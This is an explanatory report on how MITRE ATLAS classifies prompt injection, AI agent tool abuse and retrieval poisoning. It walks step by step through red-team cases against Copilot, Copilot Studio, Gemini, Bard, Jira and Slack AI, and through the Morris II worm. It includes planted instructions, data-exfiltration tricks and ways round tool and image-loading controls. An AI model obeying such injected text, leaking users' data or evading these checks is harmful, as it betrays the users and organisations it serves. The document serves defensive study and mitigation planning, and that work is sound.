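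In October 2025 MITRE added mitigations to ATLAS that limit an agent's permissions, require a person to approve its actions, and restrict its tools once untrusted data has entered the context. These can help even when a prompt injection succeeds. MITRE links them to AI Agent Tool Invocation and to the entries on collecting and sending out data, but not to prompt injection (T0051). A defender who looks up only T0051 in that version will find ways to prevent injection but none to limit the damage afterwards.

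D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the digital objects, or artifacts, that both involve. Its *Direct* and *Indirect* entries on prompt injection repeat the ATLAS definitions but have no artifacts attached, so D3FEND has no basis for inferring a defence against either.

There is a reasonable case for combining the categories, since attackers often use the same tricks for both, such as assigning the model a new role. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the prompt in the Morris II worm begins with a part that its creators call a jailbreak. That part is meant to give the attacker's instructions priority, which Willison would call injection. Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above a document's may also help against both. A single family of entries therefore works well enough for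 recording what an attacker did, but it is a poor guide to choosing defences, because an assistant that reads strangers' email can do well on jailbreak tests and still be vulnerable to injection.

### Learning, writing, hiding and delivering

An adversary who knows how an application works can write a better injection. Discover LLM System Information (T0069) covers finding the system prompt, the delimiters that separate parts of the context, and keywords with special meaning to the model, such as function names. When Zenity's researchers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, they found delimiters and function names by probing the assistant and studying its replies, then used what they had learned in the email they sent.

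Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) covers obtaining the system prompt by injection or from a configuration file. The third part of T0069 covers almost the same act, but for a different purpose. MITRE files T0069 under Discovery because the adversary wants to learn the system's capabilities and get around its guardrails. It files T0056 under Exfiltration because a system prompt can be valuable intellectual property. MITRE last edited T0056 on 12 March 2025, the day it created T0069, so the overlap is probably deliberate. Still, two analysts could record the same theft under different identifiers. Operators can prepare for both by assuming that users will eventually read the system prompt and keeping passwords and keys out of it.

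LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) covers writing a malicious prompt and refining it until it works reliably. MITRE files it under Resource Development, the tactic for preparations, because it need not involve the victim. Zenity's researchers worked by trial and error on their own instance of Copilot, and the Morris II team tested prompts on a public model. The victim's logs would not show this testing, and the adversary may already know that the prompt works on the same product before emailing it to the victim.

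LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) covers hiding prompt text from a person who might notice it. MITRE's examples are tiny text, text in the colour of the background, and hidden elements of a web page. In another case, researchers used invisible Unicode characters, which a code editor doesn't display. All of these methods work because the program passes text to the model that the person can't see on the screen. They fail if the program shows the user exactly what the model will receive. The entry's description mentions only hiding text from the user, not disguising it from an automatic filter, for example by encoding it or writing it in another language.

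MITRE has two entries for how malicious text is delivered. In Drive-by Compromise (T0078), a user visits a malicious web page, or an agent fetches one for the user. In Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093), the adversary puts the text into a system that the victim already uses. This can be any application that accepts outside text, including email, shared documents and help desks. The text may stay there for a long time and affect several users and AI tools, so MITRE lists T0093 under both Initial Access and Persistence.

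The distinction is useful to a defender because a company can limit which websites its assistant opens, but it can't stop accepting email or support tickets. It has to limit what the assistant may do after reading them.

MITRE created the delivery entries in April and October 2025 and has applied them unevenly to older cases. T0093 appears in six case studies, four of which describe attacks from 2023 and 2024. Morris II also starts with an email, but MITRE classifies sending that email as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The Bing Chat case has no Drive-by Compromise step, although the user had the malicious page open in a browser. Its only Initial Access step is the chatbot coaxing details out of the user, which MITRE treats as a form of phishing. That step happened after the injection had worked. Counting case studies by technique therefore understates how often these delivery routes appear.

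### Text that copies itself

LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) covers injections that make a model repeat the malicious text in its output. MITRE files it under Persistence because the copies keep the attack going, and notes that adversaries usually combine it with other instructions, such as one to leak data. The entry's only example is the Morris II worm, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in March 2024.

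The target was an email assistant that stores incoming mail and drafts replies, using past messages as background. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* divides the malicious text into three parts: one that gets the model to give the text priority, one that tells it to reproduce the text, and one that carries the harmful task. The attack then goes through these steps:

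1. The attacker sends an email containing the text. The assistant processes it automatically and stores it with the rest of the user's mail.
2. Later the assistant drafts a reply to someone else and retrieves the stored email because it seems relevant.
3. The model follows the instructions, copies the text into the draft and adds sensitive details from its context, such as addresses and phone numbers.
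4. The reply goes to another person whose assistant works the same way, and that assistant stores the text in turn.

The researchers tested the worm in a closed environment with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the messages that an infected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. A worm grows only if each infected machine infects more than one other on average, so at that rate each infected assistant would have to write more than five messages to others of the same kind before somebody found the email and deleted it.

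The figure applies to one design of assistant. The researchers called the worm "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still store, retrieve and process the email without human approval. If a person has to approve each reply, they may notice a strange block of text before it goes out. Nobody has reported Morris II spreading through public email, and the researchers showed only that such a worm is possible.

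Self-replicating attacks have since targeted other products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts published injection attacks by how many stages of a full intrusion they complete, from first access to final damage. It includes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that targets AI coding assistants and uses code repositories to persist and spread. Two of the three AI worms in the collection completed five stages, more than attacks in any other category typically completed. The sample is very small, but the pattern is plausible because a worm needs persistence and a means of spreading to count as one.

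Morris II also illustrates LLM Data Leakage (T0057). MITRE says the leaked information may come from the model's training data, from data sources connected to the model, or from other users. An operator can prevent leaks from connected sources by limiting what the assistant may retrieve, and leaks between users by keeping their sessions apart. Neither measure removes a secret that the model memorised during training, so the developer has to keep secrets out of the training data. For T0057, MITRE again recommends guardrails, guidelines and training, plus checking the model's output for personal data.

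### Do newer models resist these attacks?

Published demonstrations show that prompt injection still worked on products in 2025. The Jira and Copilot Studio attacks in ATLAS both date from June of that year, and the Jira attack succeeded with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a wider range of successful attacks. Researchers used calendar invitations to make Google Assistant operate household devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. In another demonstration, a prompt injection led to control of the computer running Claude's computer-use application.

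*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) tests whether an older attack still works on a newer model. It recreates an email worm that appears to be Morris II and runs it on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, several months after the original worm. According to the paper, the exploit remained effective. However, the worm could act only when the assistant retrieved the malicious text, which was most likely when a request concerned Libya, because the text lay close to messages on that subject in the assistant's index. The experiment covered only one model, and commercial assistants may have filters that it lacked.

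None of this measures how often an attack succeeds on the leading models of 2026. MITRE's case studies have no field for a success rate, and a demonstration needs only one successful prompt. Of the results described here, only the Morris II experiment measured a success rate, on an assistant the researchers set up themselves. ATLAS has even less evidence on jailbreaks, since its one entry on them doesn't name the methods that worked on particular models.

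A low success rate can also be misleading. If an injection works once in a hundred independent attempts, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Practising on a private copy of the product can raise the odds further. A fix may also stop one prompt but not the next, and MITRE's case study on Copilot Studio includes this warning.

Organisations can get better figures by attacking their own assistants. MITRE (2026) reports that the Secure AI project has written test scenarios for this purpose, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code lets a tester swap models, so a company can run the same attack on its current model and a possible replacement. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to publish the code and build it into Caldera, its free tool for simulating attacks.

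## How does ATLAS describe the abuse of plugins and agent tools?

In the attack on Dana, the theft began when the model called the mailbox tool. MITRE's main entry for that step is AML.T0053, which covers an adversary getting a model to call its connected tools. MITRE created the entry in October 2023, when ChatGPT's plugins were the best-known example of such tools. In 2025 it added entries for discovering an agent's tools (T0084), collecting data through them (T0085.001), getting the data out (T0086 and T0077) and making an injected instruction wait until a safeguard no longer applies (T0094).

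### From plugin compromise to tool invocation

MITRE first called T0053 "LLM Plugin Compromise". The name suggests that the adversary breaks the plugin, and at least one other catalogue uses T0053 in that sense. *Insecure Plugin*, a threat entry from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists T0053 as a counterpart. The entry describes an adversary who exploits a plugin's security flaws by writing a prompt that makes the model pass the plugin malicious input.

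The same FINOS entry points to OWASP's *Insecure Plugin Design*, which gives examples of such flaws. One weather plugin accepts the web address it fetches forecasts from, so a malicious user can supply the address of a site they control and bring that site's text into the model's context. Another plugin accepts unchecked free text in a single field, so an attacker can learn about the system from its error messages and then exploit a known vulnerability in other software. Developers can fix both plugins by restricting what they accept.

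In the ChatGPT exercise in ATLAS, from May 2023, Johann Rehberger of Embrace the Red put a malicious prompt on a public web page. When a user's question led ChatGPT to fetch the page with WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites, the prompt entered the context. ChatGPT's reply then leaked the user's conversation through an image, as in the attack on Dana. Rehberger also showed that the page could make ChatGPT call a second plugin, from the travel company Expedia, without the user asking for it. MITRE files only the Expedia call under T0053.

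The weakness was that ChatGPT followed instructions from a web page. WebPilot fetched the page and Expedia's plugin received a call from ChatGPT, as their developers intended. MITRE's record lists no fault in either plugin.

In September 2025 MITRE renamed the entry AI Agent Tool Invocation. In the revised description, an adversary with access to an agent uses it to invoke tools. According to MITRE, the adversary may gain higher privileges through calls to connected applications, sensitive information from connected data sources, and the ability to run commands if the model is connected to a command interpreter. None of these requires a faulty tool. The new name therefore reflects that the tool usually works as designed and that the adversary has misdirected the model calling it.

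Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. Repairing the tool doesn't help, because an email tool that works correctly will still send stolen records when the model tells it to. The defender has to limit which calls the model can make, what values it can put in them, and what it can do after reading untrusted text.

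Some of the old language survives. In version 5.1.0, MITRE's note on how guardrails help against T0053 still refers to "plugin compromise".

In the July 2026 data, MITRE adds to the entry that an agent may trigger an application that isn't one of its tools by opening a deep link (an address that opens an installed application, sometimes at a particular action). Such a link might start a call in a phone application. MITRE warns that this can bypass the confirmation a user would normally see. A list of an agent's tools may therefore leave out some of what the agent can do on a computer or phone.

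### Finding out what an agent can do

Anyone can read the manual of a popular chatbot, but a company's own agent may have tools and data sources that outsiders know nothing about. Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) covers finding out. An adversary may read the agent's configuration files or the dashboard where staff set it up. It may also be enough to ask: MITRE's example is the question "What tools do you have access to?" The entry has three sub-techniques:

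- *Embedded Knowledge* (T0084.000) covers the data sources the agent can read, which may hold customer data, internal policies or even passwords.
- *Tool Definitions* (T0084.001) covers the tools it can call. The answer may reveal both a store of documents worth stealing and a means of getting them out, such as an email tool.
- *Activation Triggers* (T0084.002) covers the events that start the agent, such as an incoming email, a new document or a keyword. An adversary who knows the trigger may be able to start the agent from outside the company.

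Tool definitions are hard to keep secret from someone who can question the agent, because they are in the model's context and the model can repeat any text there.

The entry overlaps with Discover LLM System Information (T0069), which MITRE created six months earlier. One sub-technique of T0069 covers function names that the adversary can use to make the model call plugins, and a tool's definition also includes a function name. Two analysts could therefore file the same discovery under different identifiers, as they could with the theft of a system prompt.

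### Collecting data and sending it out

Once adversaries know what an agent can reach, they can prompt it to retrieve data through its tools, a technique ATLAS lists as AI Agent Tools (T0085.001). The technique belongs to a broader entry on collecting data from a company's AI services, where MITRE notes that an agent may have access to data that ordinary users can't open directly. In that case, a user can obtain the data by asking the agent for it.

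Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) covers getting data out through a tool that can write data. The model includes the stolen data in the values it passes to the tool, such as the body of an email. MITRE's other variants include creating or changing a document, updating a customer record, and generating an image or video. Such a call may look like normal work in the company's logs because the agent is authorised to use the tool.

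The attack by Cato Networks, published in June 2025, shows that data can leak through a write inside the victim's own system. The target was Jira Service Management, a help desk product from the software company Atlassian, used with Atlassian's MCP server. The server lets a model read, summarise and answer support tickets. According to MITRE's case study, the attack went as follows:

1. The researchers studied the MCP server and used an ordinary web search to find organisations with public Atlassian service portals.
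2. They wrote a prompt asking for details of all other support tickets to appear in a reply to their own ticket.
3. They submitted the prompt as a new ticket on the public portal.
4. A support engineer used Claude Sonnet to help resolve the ticket, as part of the normal workflow, and the model followed the prompt.
5. The model called one Atlassian tool to collect the other tickets and another to post their contents as a reply.
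6. The researchers read the reply on the portal.

Blocking unknown servers and email addresses would not have stopped the tickets from leaking, because customers are supposed to see replies to their own tickets. The case study doesn't record a response from Atlassian.

MITRE classifies the tool calls in step 5 under Privilege Escalation. The label fits because the researchers were only allowed to submit a ticket, but were able to use the engineer's access through the engineer's assistant, without any change to the engineer's own privileges.

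A single tool call can match several entries. MITRE divides the Jira attack's calls among T0053 for using the tools, T0085.001 for collecting the tickets and T0086 for posting them. The Copilot Studio case study lists T0085.001 and T0086 but not T0053, so a search for T0053 in version 5.1.0 misses one of the most detailed examples of tool abuse in the catalogue.

The description of T0086 has since become broader. The revised version, which appears in MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers both legitimate tools directed by an adversary and tools that are themselves malicious. A malicious tool can also change what a legitimate tool sends, and where, during the victim's normal use. In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates T0086 as realized but T0053 as only demonstrated. These ratings look inconsistent, because exfiltration through a tool requires someone to call it. The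 broader description may explain the difference. If the real incident involved a malicious tool, the victim may have called it rather than the adversary.

Tools with write access can do damage besides leaking data. A later ATLAS entry, T0101, covers using an agent's tools to destroy files or data. MITRE D3FEND reproduces the entry as *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*.

### Leaks through links and images

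Data can also leave without a tool call. In LLM Response Rendering (T0077), the model only writes a reply, and the user's client (the browser page or application that displays the reply) sends the data. MITRE defines the technique as getting a model to include private information in its reply that the user can't see when the client displays it. The image in Dana's summary is an example.

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI used a link instead. The assistant's reply contained what looked like an error message, with a link to log in again. The link's address included the victim's secret key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the adversary.

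One defence against leaks through images is to limit which sites the client may load them from. Google's chatbot Bard had such a limit when Embrace the Red attacked it in November 2023. Its Content Security Policy, a list of the sites a page may load content from, blocked images from arbitrary servers but allowed them from Google's own domains. Google lets anyone host small programs, called Apps Scripts, on those domains, so the researcher wrote one that saved any data sent in its web address to a Google Doc.

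He then put the malicious prompt in another Google Doc and shared it with the target user. Bard could read the user's documents through its extensions. When the user asked a question that made Bard retrieve the shared document, the prompt caused Bard to reply with an image whose address pointed to the script and contained the conversation. The browser allowed the request because it went to Google.

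According to MITRE, Bard could still display images after Google fixed the problem, and the Content Security Policy hadn't changed, so Google may have begun filtering data out of web addresses. The original defence was weak because the policy approved domains on which strangers could also run programs. Other companies that host customers' content on their own domains could make the same mistake.

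The Serverless sub-technique (AML.T0008.004) covers the way the researcher got around the list, which was to host the attack on a cloud provider's domain. Its description mentions both Google Apps Scripts and Content Security Policies. But MITRE mapped the Bard step to the parent technique, which covers acquiring infrastructure, and rated Serverless only "feasible". The Bard exercise targeted a real product, which looks like enough evidence to rate Serverless "demonstrated".

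### Instructions that wait for a later turn

Some assistants block certain tools just after reading outside text. In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094), the adversary gets round this control by telling the model to act later, when a particular word appears or the user sends another message. MITRE files the technique under Defense Evasion.

The example is an attack on Google Gemini that Embrace the Red demonstrated in February 2024. Gemini had a control that stopped it calling tools with access to sensitive user data in the same turn that untrusted text entered the context. A turn is one message from the user together with everything the assistant does before its reply is complete. The attack spread its work over two turns:

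1. The researcher sent the victim a long email with a malicious prompt in its body.
2. The victim asked Gemini to summarise the email or do something else with it. The email was untrusted, so the control applied for that turn.
3. The prompt presented a further instruction as the email's main content and asked Gemini to print it. That instruction concerned what to do when the user made a new request.
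4. The victim sent another message. No new untrusted text arrived, so the control no longer applied, and Gemini followed the waiting instruction.
5. Gemini used its Workspace Extension, which connects it to the user's files, to find a private document and put its text into the chat.

The tool restriction worked as designed but ended too soon, because the email's text was still in the context during the next turn. The prompt asked Gemini to print the instruction, so it probably also appeared in Gemini's own earlier reply, where a control that checks for outside documents might not detect that it came from someone else.

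The demonstration stopped when the document appeared in the victim's chat, so the researcher showed that it could be read without authorisation, but not that it could be leaked. An adversary would have needed a further step, such as getting the chat to load an image, to receive the text. MITRE's case study doesn't record how Google responded.

A stricter control would keep the restriction in place for as long as the outside text remains in the context. This would have stopped the Gemini attack, but after asking for a summary of one email, a user might have to confirm every search of their files until they started a new conversation.

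### The Copilot Studio attack, step by step

Zenity's attack on a customer service agent is a clear example of how MITRE maps tool abuse, because each stage depends on what the researchers learned in the previous one. Zenity modelled the agent on one that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its customer service. The agent was meant to email each customer's request, with the relevant history, to a suitable consultant.

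The table follows MITRE's case study, with wording shortened.

| Step | What the researchers did | Tactic | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for support addresses on the organisation's website, wrote to them and checked the automatic replies for signs of an AI agent | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (T0006) |
| 2 | Wrote a prompt telling any agent in the inbox to reply to an address of their choice | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) |
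| 3 | Emailed the prompt to the inbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) |
| 4 | Received a reply at the chosen address, which confirmed that an agent was present and had followed the prompt | Execution | Indirect prompt injection (T0051.001) |
| 5 | Concluded that incoming email starts the agent | Discovery | Activation Triggers (T0084.002) |
| 6 | Concluded that the agent has a tool for sending email | Discovery | Tool Definitions (T0084.001) |
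| 7 | Continued to send prompts by email and read the answers | AI Model Access | Access through an AI-enabled product (T0047) |
| 8 | Changed the prompt to ask about other data sources and tools | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) |
| 9 | Found that the agent could read a file listing the owners of customer accounts | Discovery | Embedded Knowledge (T0084.000) |
| 10 | Found that it could retrieve records from Salesforce, the customer database | Discovery | Tool Definitions (T0084.001) |
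| 11 | Wrote a final prompt using what they had learned | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) |
| 12 | Had the agent retrieve the whole file of account owners | Collection | RAG Databases (T0085.000) |
| 13 | Had the agent retrieve every record in the customer database | Collection | AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) |
| 14 | Had the agent email everything to their address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) |

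The researchers tested whether they could get data out before they knew what data the agent could access. Their first prompt asked only for a reply to a different address, a harmless request that a filter for dangerous content would probably pass. The reply showed that the inbox had an agent that followed instructions from strangers and could write to any address.

The attack also shows that tactics don't have to occur in the order the ATLAS matrix lists them. The researchers returned to Resource Development at step 11, after several rounds of Execution and Discovery, because they needed the names of the data sources to write the final prompt. A defender who noticed the odd replies at steps 4 to 10 would have had time to act before any customer data left.

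Seven of the 14 steps use entries that Zenity helped MITRE write in September 2025, about three months after the exercise. The close fit is partly because Zenity supplied both the attack and much of the vocabulary for it. Even so, MITRE lists no injection after step 8, although steps 12 to 14 each depend on the agent following another injected prompt.

The agent's permissions made the attack much worse. The agent needed to email only consultants, but its email tool could also write to strangers. If the tool had been restricted to staff addresses, it would have sent the researchers nothing at steps 4 and 14. The agent also needed only one customer's history at a time, but the Salesforce tool returned every record. Microsoft quickly acknowledged the report and fixed the problem on its side, but whoever builds an agent in Copilot Studio still has to decide which tools and records it gets.

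### Which mitigations MITRE recommends

In version 5.1.0, MITRE links eight mitigations to T0053. Three act on the model or its inputs and outputs: guardrails, guidelines and model alignment. The other five limit what the agent can do even if the model follows an adversary's prompt. These five have a created date of 29 October 2025, two years and four days after T0053's.

| Mitigation | What it requires | T0053 | T0085.001 | T0086 |
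|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0026) | An agent with elevated rights, or with several users, gets only the permissions its task needs | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0027) | An agent acting for one person never has rights that the person lacks | yes | yes | yes |
| AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (M0028) | A tool shared by several agents takes on the restrictions of the agent calling it | yes | yes | no |
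| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) | A person approves actions before the agent takes them | yes | no | yes |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (M0030) | The program blocks automatic tool calls, or asks the user, once untrusted text is in the context | yes | no | yes |

T0077, T0084 and T0094 have no mitigations in that version. The gap is strangest for T0077, because ordinary software can prevent the leak regardless of what the model writes. A client can refuse to load images from outside addresses, or show the full address of a link before the user follows it. M0028 is also not linked to T0086, although restricting the addresses an email tool can write to is the kind of setting that would have stopped Zenity's researchers.

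MITRE D3FEND doesn't fill these gaps. Its entries for *Tool Definitions* and T0086 repeat the ATLAS descriptions but have no artifacts attached.

The five measures protect against different attacks. M0026 fits the Copilot Studio case well, since the agent there could read and send far more than its job required. M0027 would stop an employee from using an assistant to open files the employee isn't allowed to see. It wouldn't have stopped the Gemini or Jira attacks, because the victim of the Gemini attack was allowed to read the document and the support engineer was presumably allowed to read the other tickets. In both attacks the adversary wanted to use the victim's own access, which an assistant still has when it correctly inherits the victim's permissions.

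Human approval could have stopped the Jira attack if the engineer had seen the full text of the reply before the model posted it. An approval box that showed only "Post reply to ticket?" would have helped little, because the engineer expected a reply. For the Copilot Studio agent, someone would have had to check each outgoing email, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. MITRE acknowledges this tradeoff and recommends more oversight for actions with serious consequences and less for minor, repetitive ones.

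M0030 is hard to apply to agents that work on strangers' messages. Every run of the customer service agent began with an outside email, so untrusted text was always present, and blocking the agent's tools whenever it was present would have stopped the agent from working at all. The practical choices for such agents are to require approval for tool use or to narrow the tools.

### Do these measures hold?

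ATLAS doesn't show whether its mitigations work. MITRE rates the maturity of each technique, but mitigations have no rating and no field for test results. In its notes, MITRE writes that a measure "can limit" or "can prevent" abuse but doesn't cite a trial. None of the six case studies compares the same product with and without a mitigation.

The available evidence is mostly about products in which researchers got round a control:

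| Control | How it failed or could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the sites from which images can load | The approved sites included domains where anyone could host a program | Attack on Bard, 2023 |
| Blocking tools after the model reads untrusted text | The block ended with the turn, but the text stayed in the context | Attack on Gemini, 2024 |
| Asking the user to confirm tool calls | A deep link can start an action without going through the agent's tools | Revised description of T0053, July 2026 |

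The attacks on Bard and Gemini are better evidence than the warning about deep links, because researchers carried them out on real products. The warning is part of a general description and includes no test or named product. Two of the controls resemble M0029 and M0030, so their failures are relevant to MITRE's advice, but they don't show that it is wrong. In each row the control covered too little: its list allowed too many domains, it applied to too few turns, or it covered only some of the ways to act.

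The literal wording of M0030 already covers the Gemini attack. MITRE recommends restricting tools once untrusted data "enters the LLM's context", whereas Google's control lasted for a single turn. But MITRE hasn't linked M0030 to T0094 in version 5.1.0, so a reader of either entry could miss this difference and build the weaker, single-turn control.

Limits on permissions seem more reliable than guardrails, guidelines and alignment, which work only if a filter or the model recognises the attack. Zenity's opening request contained little to mark it as an attack. If an email tool accepts only staff addresses, however, the program rejects any other address, no matter how persuasive the injected text is. The fix for Copilot Studio is also uncertain, because it stopped the prompts that Zenity had reported, but MITRE warns that others may succeed.

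Even so, none of the six exercises tested an agent with narrow permissions, so the case for permission limits rests on how programs enforce them and on what would have happened in these attacks if the limits had been in place. The limits also can't help when the agent needs the same access the adversary wants. A support assistant that must read old tickets and reply to new ones can copy text from the old tickets into its replies, unless the program checks the contents of each reply or a person reads it first.

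## How does ATLAS describe the poisoning of retrieved documents?

ATLAS has seven entries on the documents that an assistant retrieves, all created in 2025. Five cover the steps of an attacker who plants text, from finding out what the assistant searches to making its answer look trustworthy. The other two cover taking passwords and documents out of the collection. Limits on an assistant's tools do little against an attacker who only wants it to give a wrong answer. If Dana asks for a supplier's account number and the assistant takes a false one from a planted document, the assistant sends nothing, and Dana makes the payment herself.

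### How a program chooses what the model reads

A retrieval system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. According to Hermes Codex's *RAG Poisoning and Knowledge Base Manipulation*, a standard system splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers) and stores the vectors in a database. A separate model, the embedding model, produces the vectors, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and looks for the closest stored vectors. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

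similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The result is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The program takes the passages with the highest scores, perhaps five or ten, and adds them to the context.

Suppose Dana asks, "What are the bank details for Hartwell Timber?" An old invoice from Hartwell might score 0.71 for similarity to the question, while a planted email that begins with the same question might score 0.93 and so rank first. (Both figures are invented.) The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true, how old it is or who wrote it. Some products also use dates, keywords or the user's permissions, but Hermes Codex traces the basic weakness to the assumption that the collection is sound.

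### The payment attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Zenity's attack of August 2024 used all five planting entries. The researchers first found out what Copilot searched, a step MITRE calls Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064). An adversary can do this by reading public documentation or questioning the system and looking for references to its sources. The researchers learned that Copilot indexed every email in a mailbox, including those the recipient had never opened, so anyone who knew the victim's address could add text to the index by sending an email. Zenity Labs says a Teams message or a calendar invitation would also have worked.

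Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) covers writing text that a system will retrieve in response to a chosen question. The researchers' email included the question "What are the bank details for TechCorp Solutions?" and answered it with the attacker's account at the Swiss bank UBS. Repeating the question an employee would type is a simple way to place a passage close to that question in the index.

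RAG Poisoning (T0070) covers getting malicious text into the retrieval index. MITRE files it under Persistence because the text stays there and takes effect whenever a matching question retrieves it. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* describes a preview in which Zenity's Michael Bargury hid instructions in a harmless-looking email. MITRE records sending the email as a separate step, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093).

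False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) covers making part of a document look like a separate search result. Zenity's researchers surrounded their bank details in a single email with copies of the labels and markers that Copilot uses to separate passages, so that part of the email looked like a passage from another document. MITRE says the adversary may also be able to forge the false document's title, author and creation date.

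According to MITRE, a false entry gets past data monitoring tools, and nobody can delete it directly. This is because the false document exists only as text inside a real one. An administrator looking through a list of indexed files would not find it. They could still remove it by deleting the email that contains it, but they would first have to find that email.

The prompt injection came after the forged passage. It began with an apology, as if the user had forgotten to mention something, then told Copilot to rely only on this email and disregard all other files. The researchers needed this instruction because the company's own records might contain the correct account, giving Copilot two answers to choose from. MITRE classifies the instruction as AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) because it changed how Copilot used its search function.

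LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) covers changing the parts of an answer that make a user trust it, such as its wording, links and suggested next steps. Its sub-technique, Citations (T0067.000), includes citing the wrong source, inventing one, and correctly citing a source that the adversary supplied. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that Copilot's references exist to show users what an answer is based on. A careful user who checks for a reference before paying may therefore trust the false answer more when it cites a source.

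Accounts differ on which source Copilot cited. In the prompt that MITRE reproduces, the researchers tell Copilot to cite the email. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a demonstration in which Copilot gave false banking information but kept the references to the original files. MITRE's definition covers both citing the email, which would be a correct reference to a planted source, and keeping the original files, which would be a wrong reference.

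Copilot gave the attacker's account details as its answer. No money moved in the exercise, and the final step MITRE lists, financial harm, depends on a victim making the transfer. Microsoft did not name a specific fix in its response. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, another attack on the same product that began with an email.

### A planted message in Slack

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could use it to steal an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service:

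1. A user posts the key in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same Slack workspace, creates a public channel and remains its only member. They post a message that starts with the key's name, so that Slack AI will retrieve it when someone asks for the key. The rest of the message tells the model to reply with an error message and a link containing the key.
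3. The user asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user hasn't joined, so it retrieves both messages.
4. Slack AI shows the false error message, and the key goes to the attacker if the user clicks on the link.

The attacker never had access to the private channel. The user's own question brought the secret and the malicious instruction into the same context.

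Slack AI's answer cited only the private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In another test, PromptArmor planted a message that made Slack AI show a phishing link when a user asked about a colleague's messages. This time, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

MITRE's case study has no T0067 step, which fits that technique's definition because the attacker's prompt didn't mention citations. The definition doesn't cover an assistant that leaves out a source on its own, although the omission misleads the user just as much. The case study also has no T0064 step, although the attacker had to know that Slack AI searched public channels the user hadn't joined.

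PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members of a workspace were meant to be able to search its public channels. This was a reasonable defence of who could read the messages, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what a message could make Slack AI do. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack announced a patch on 21 August, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. MITRE's case study mentions neither the reply nor the patch.

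On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also started to search uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that a PDF with hidden instructions would work if an employee downloaded it and uploaded it to Slack. In that case, the attacker wouldn't need a Slack account. Administrators could turn off file search.

### Taking passwords and documents out of the index

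In the Slack attack, the step that retrieved the key is RAG Credential Harvesting (T0082), which covers passwords and keys that have ended up in indexed documents, often by accident. RAG Databases (T0085.000) covers prompting an assistant to retrieve any kind of document, and MITRE notes that the index can include most of an organisation's internal documents.

An attacker who has taken over an employee's account can, without planting anything, ask the assistant where the passwords are and save hours of searching through folders. Zenity Labs demonstrated this with Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, and reported that it bypassed data loss prevention, software that watches for misuse of confidential files. Zenity's free tool LOLCopilot automates part of the work by finding a user's closest collaborators, documents and password reset emails. Zenity also found more than 1,000 Copilot Studio bots belonging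 to Fortune 500 companies that anyone on the internet could use without logging in, and extracted sensitive material, including legal documents, from such bots.

Credential harvesting is a special case of collecting documents, but the separate entry is useful because the remedies differ. A company can scan its collection for passwords, remove them and issue new ones. The contracts and reports have to stay searchable for the assistant to be useful, so the company has to limit which of them each account can reach.

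### False answers and hidden instructions

An attacker may plant a document to make the assistant repeat a false statement or follow a hidden instruction. Zenity's email contained both a false account number and an instruction to ignore other sources. Under MITRE's description of T0066, crafted content can accompany a prompt injection or stand alone.

A false statement is harder to detect than an embedded command. "TechCorp's account is at UBS in Geneva" looks like an ordinary business email, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it. A model trained never to follow instructions in documents would still repeat the false account details, because its job is to report the contents of documents. Restricting the assistant's tools wouldn't prevent this either.

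The best place to stop false statements is where documents enter the collection. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security vendor, argues that a security team has more influence over who can write to the data than over the poisoned text. A company could, for example, have the assistant answer questions about payments only from records that its finance staff maintain. Staff can also confirm new bank details by calling a number they already have. Excluding all outside email would stop Zenity's attack too, but many people want an assistant to read their email for them.

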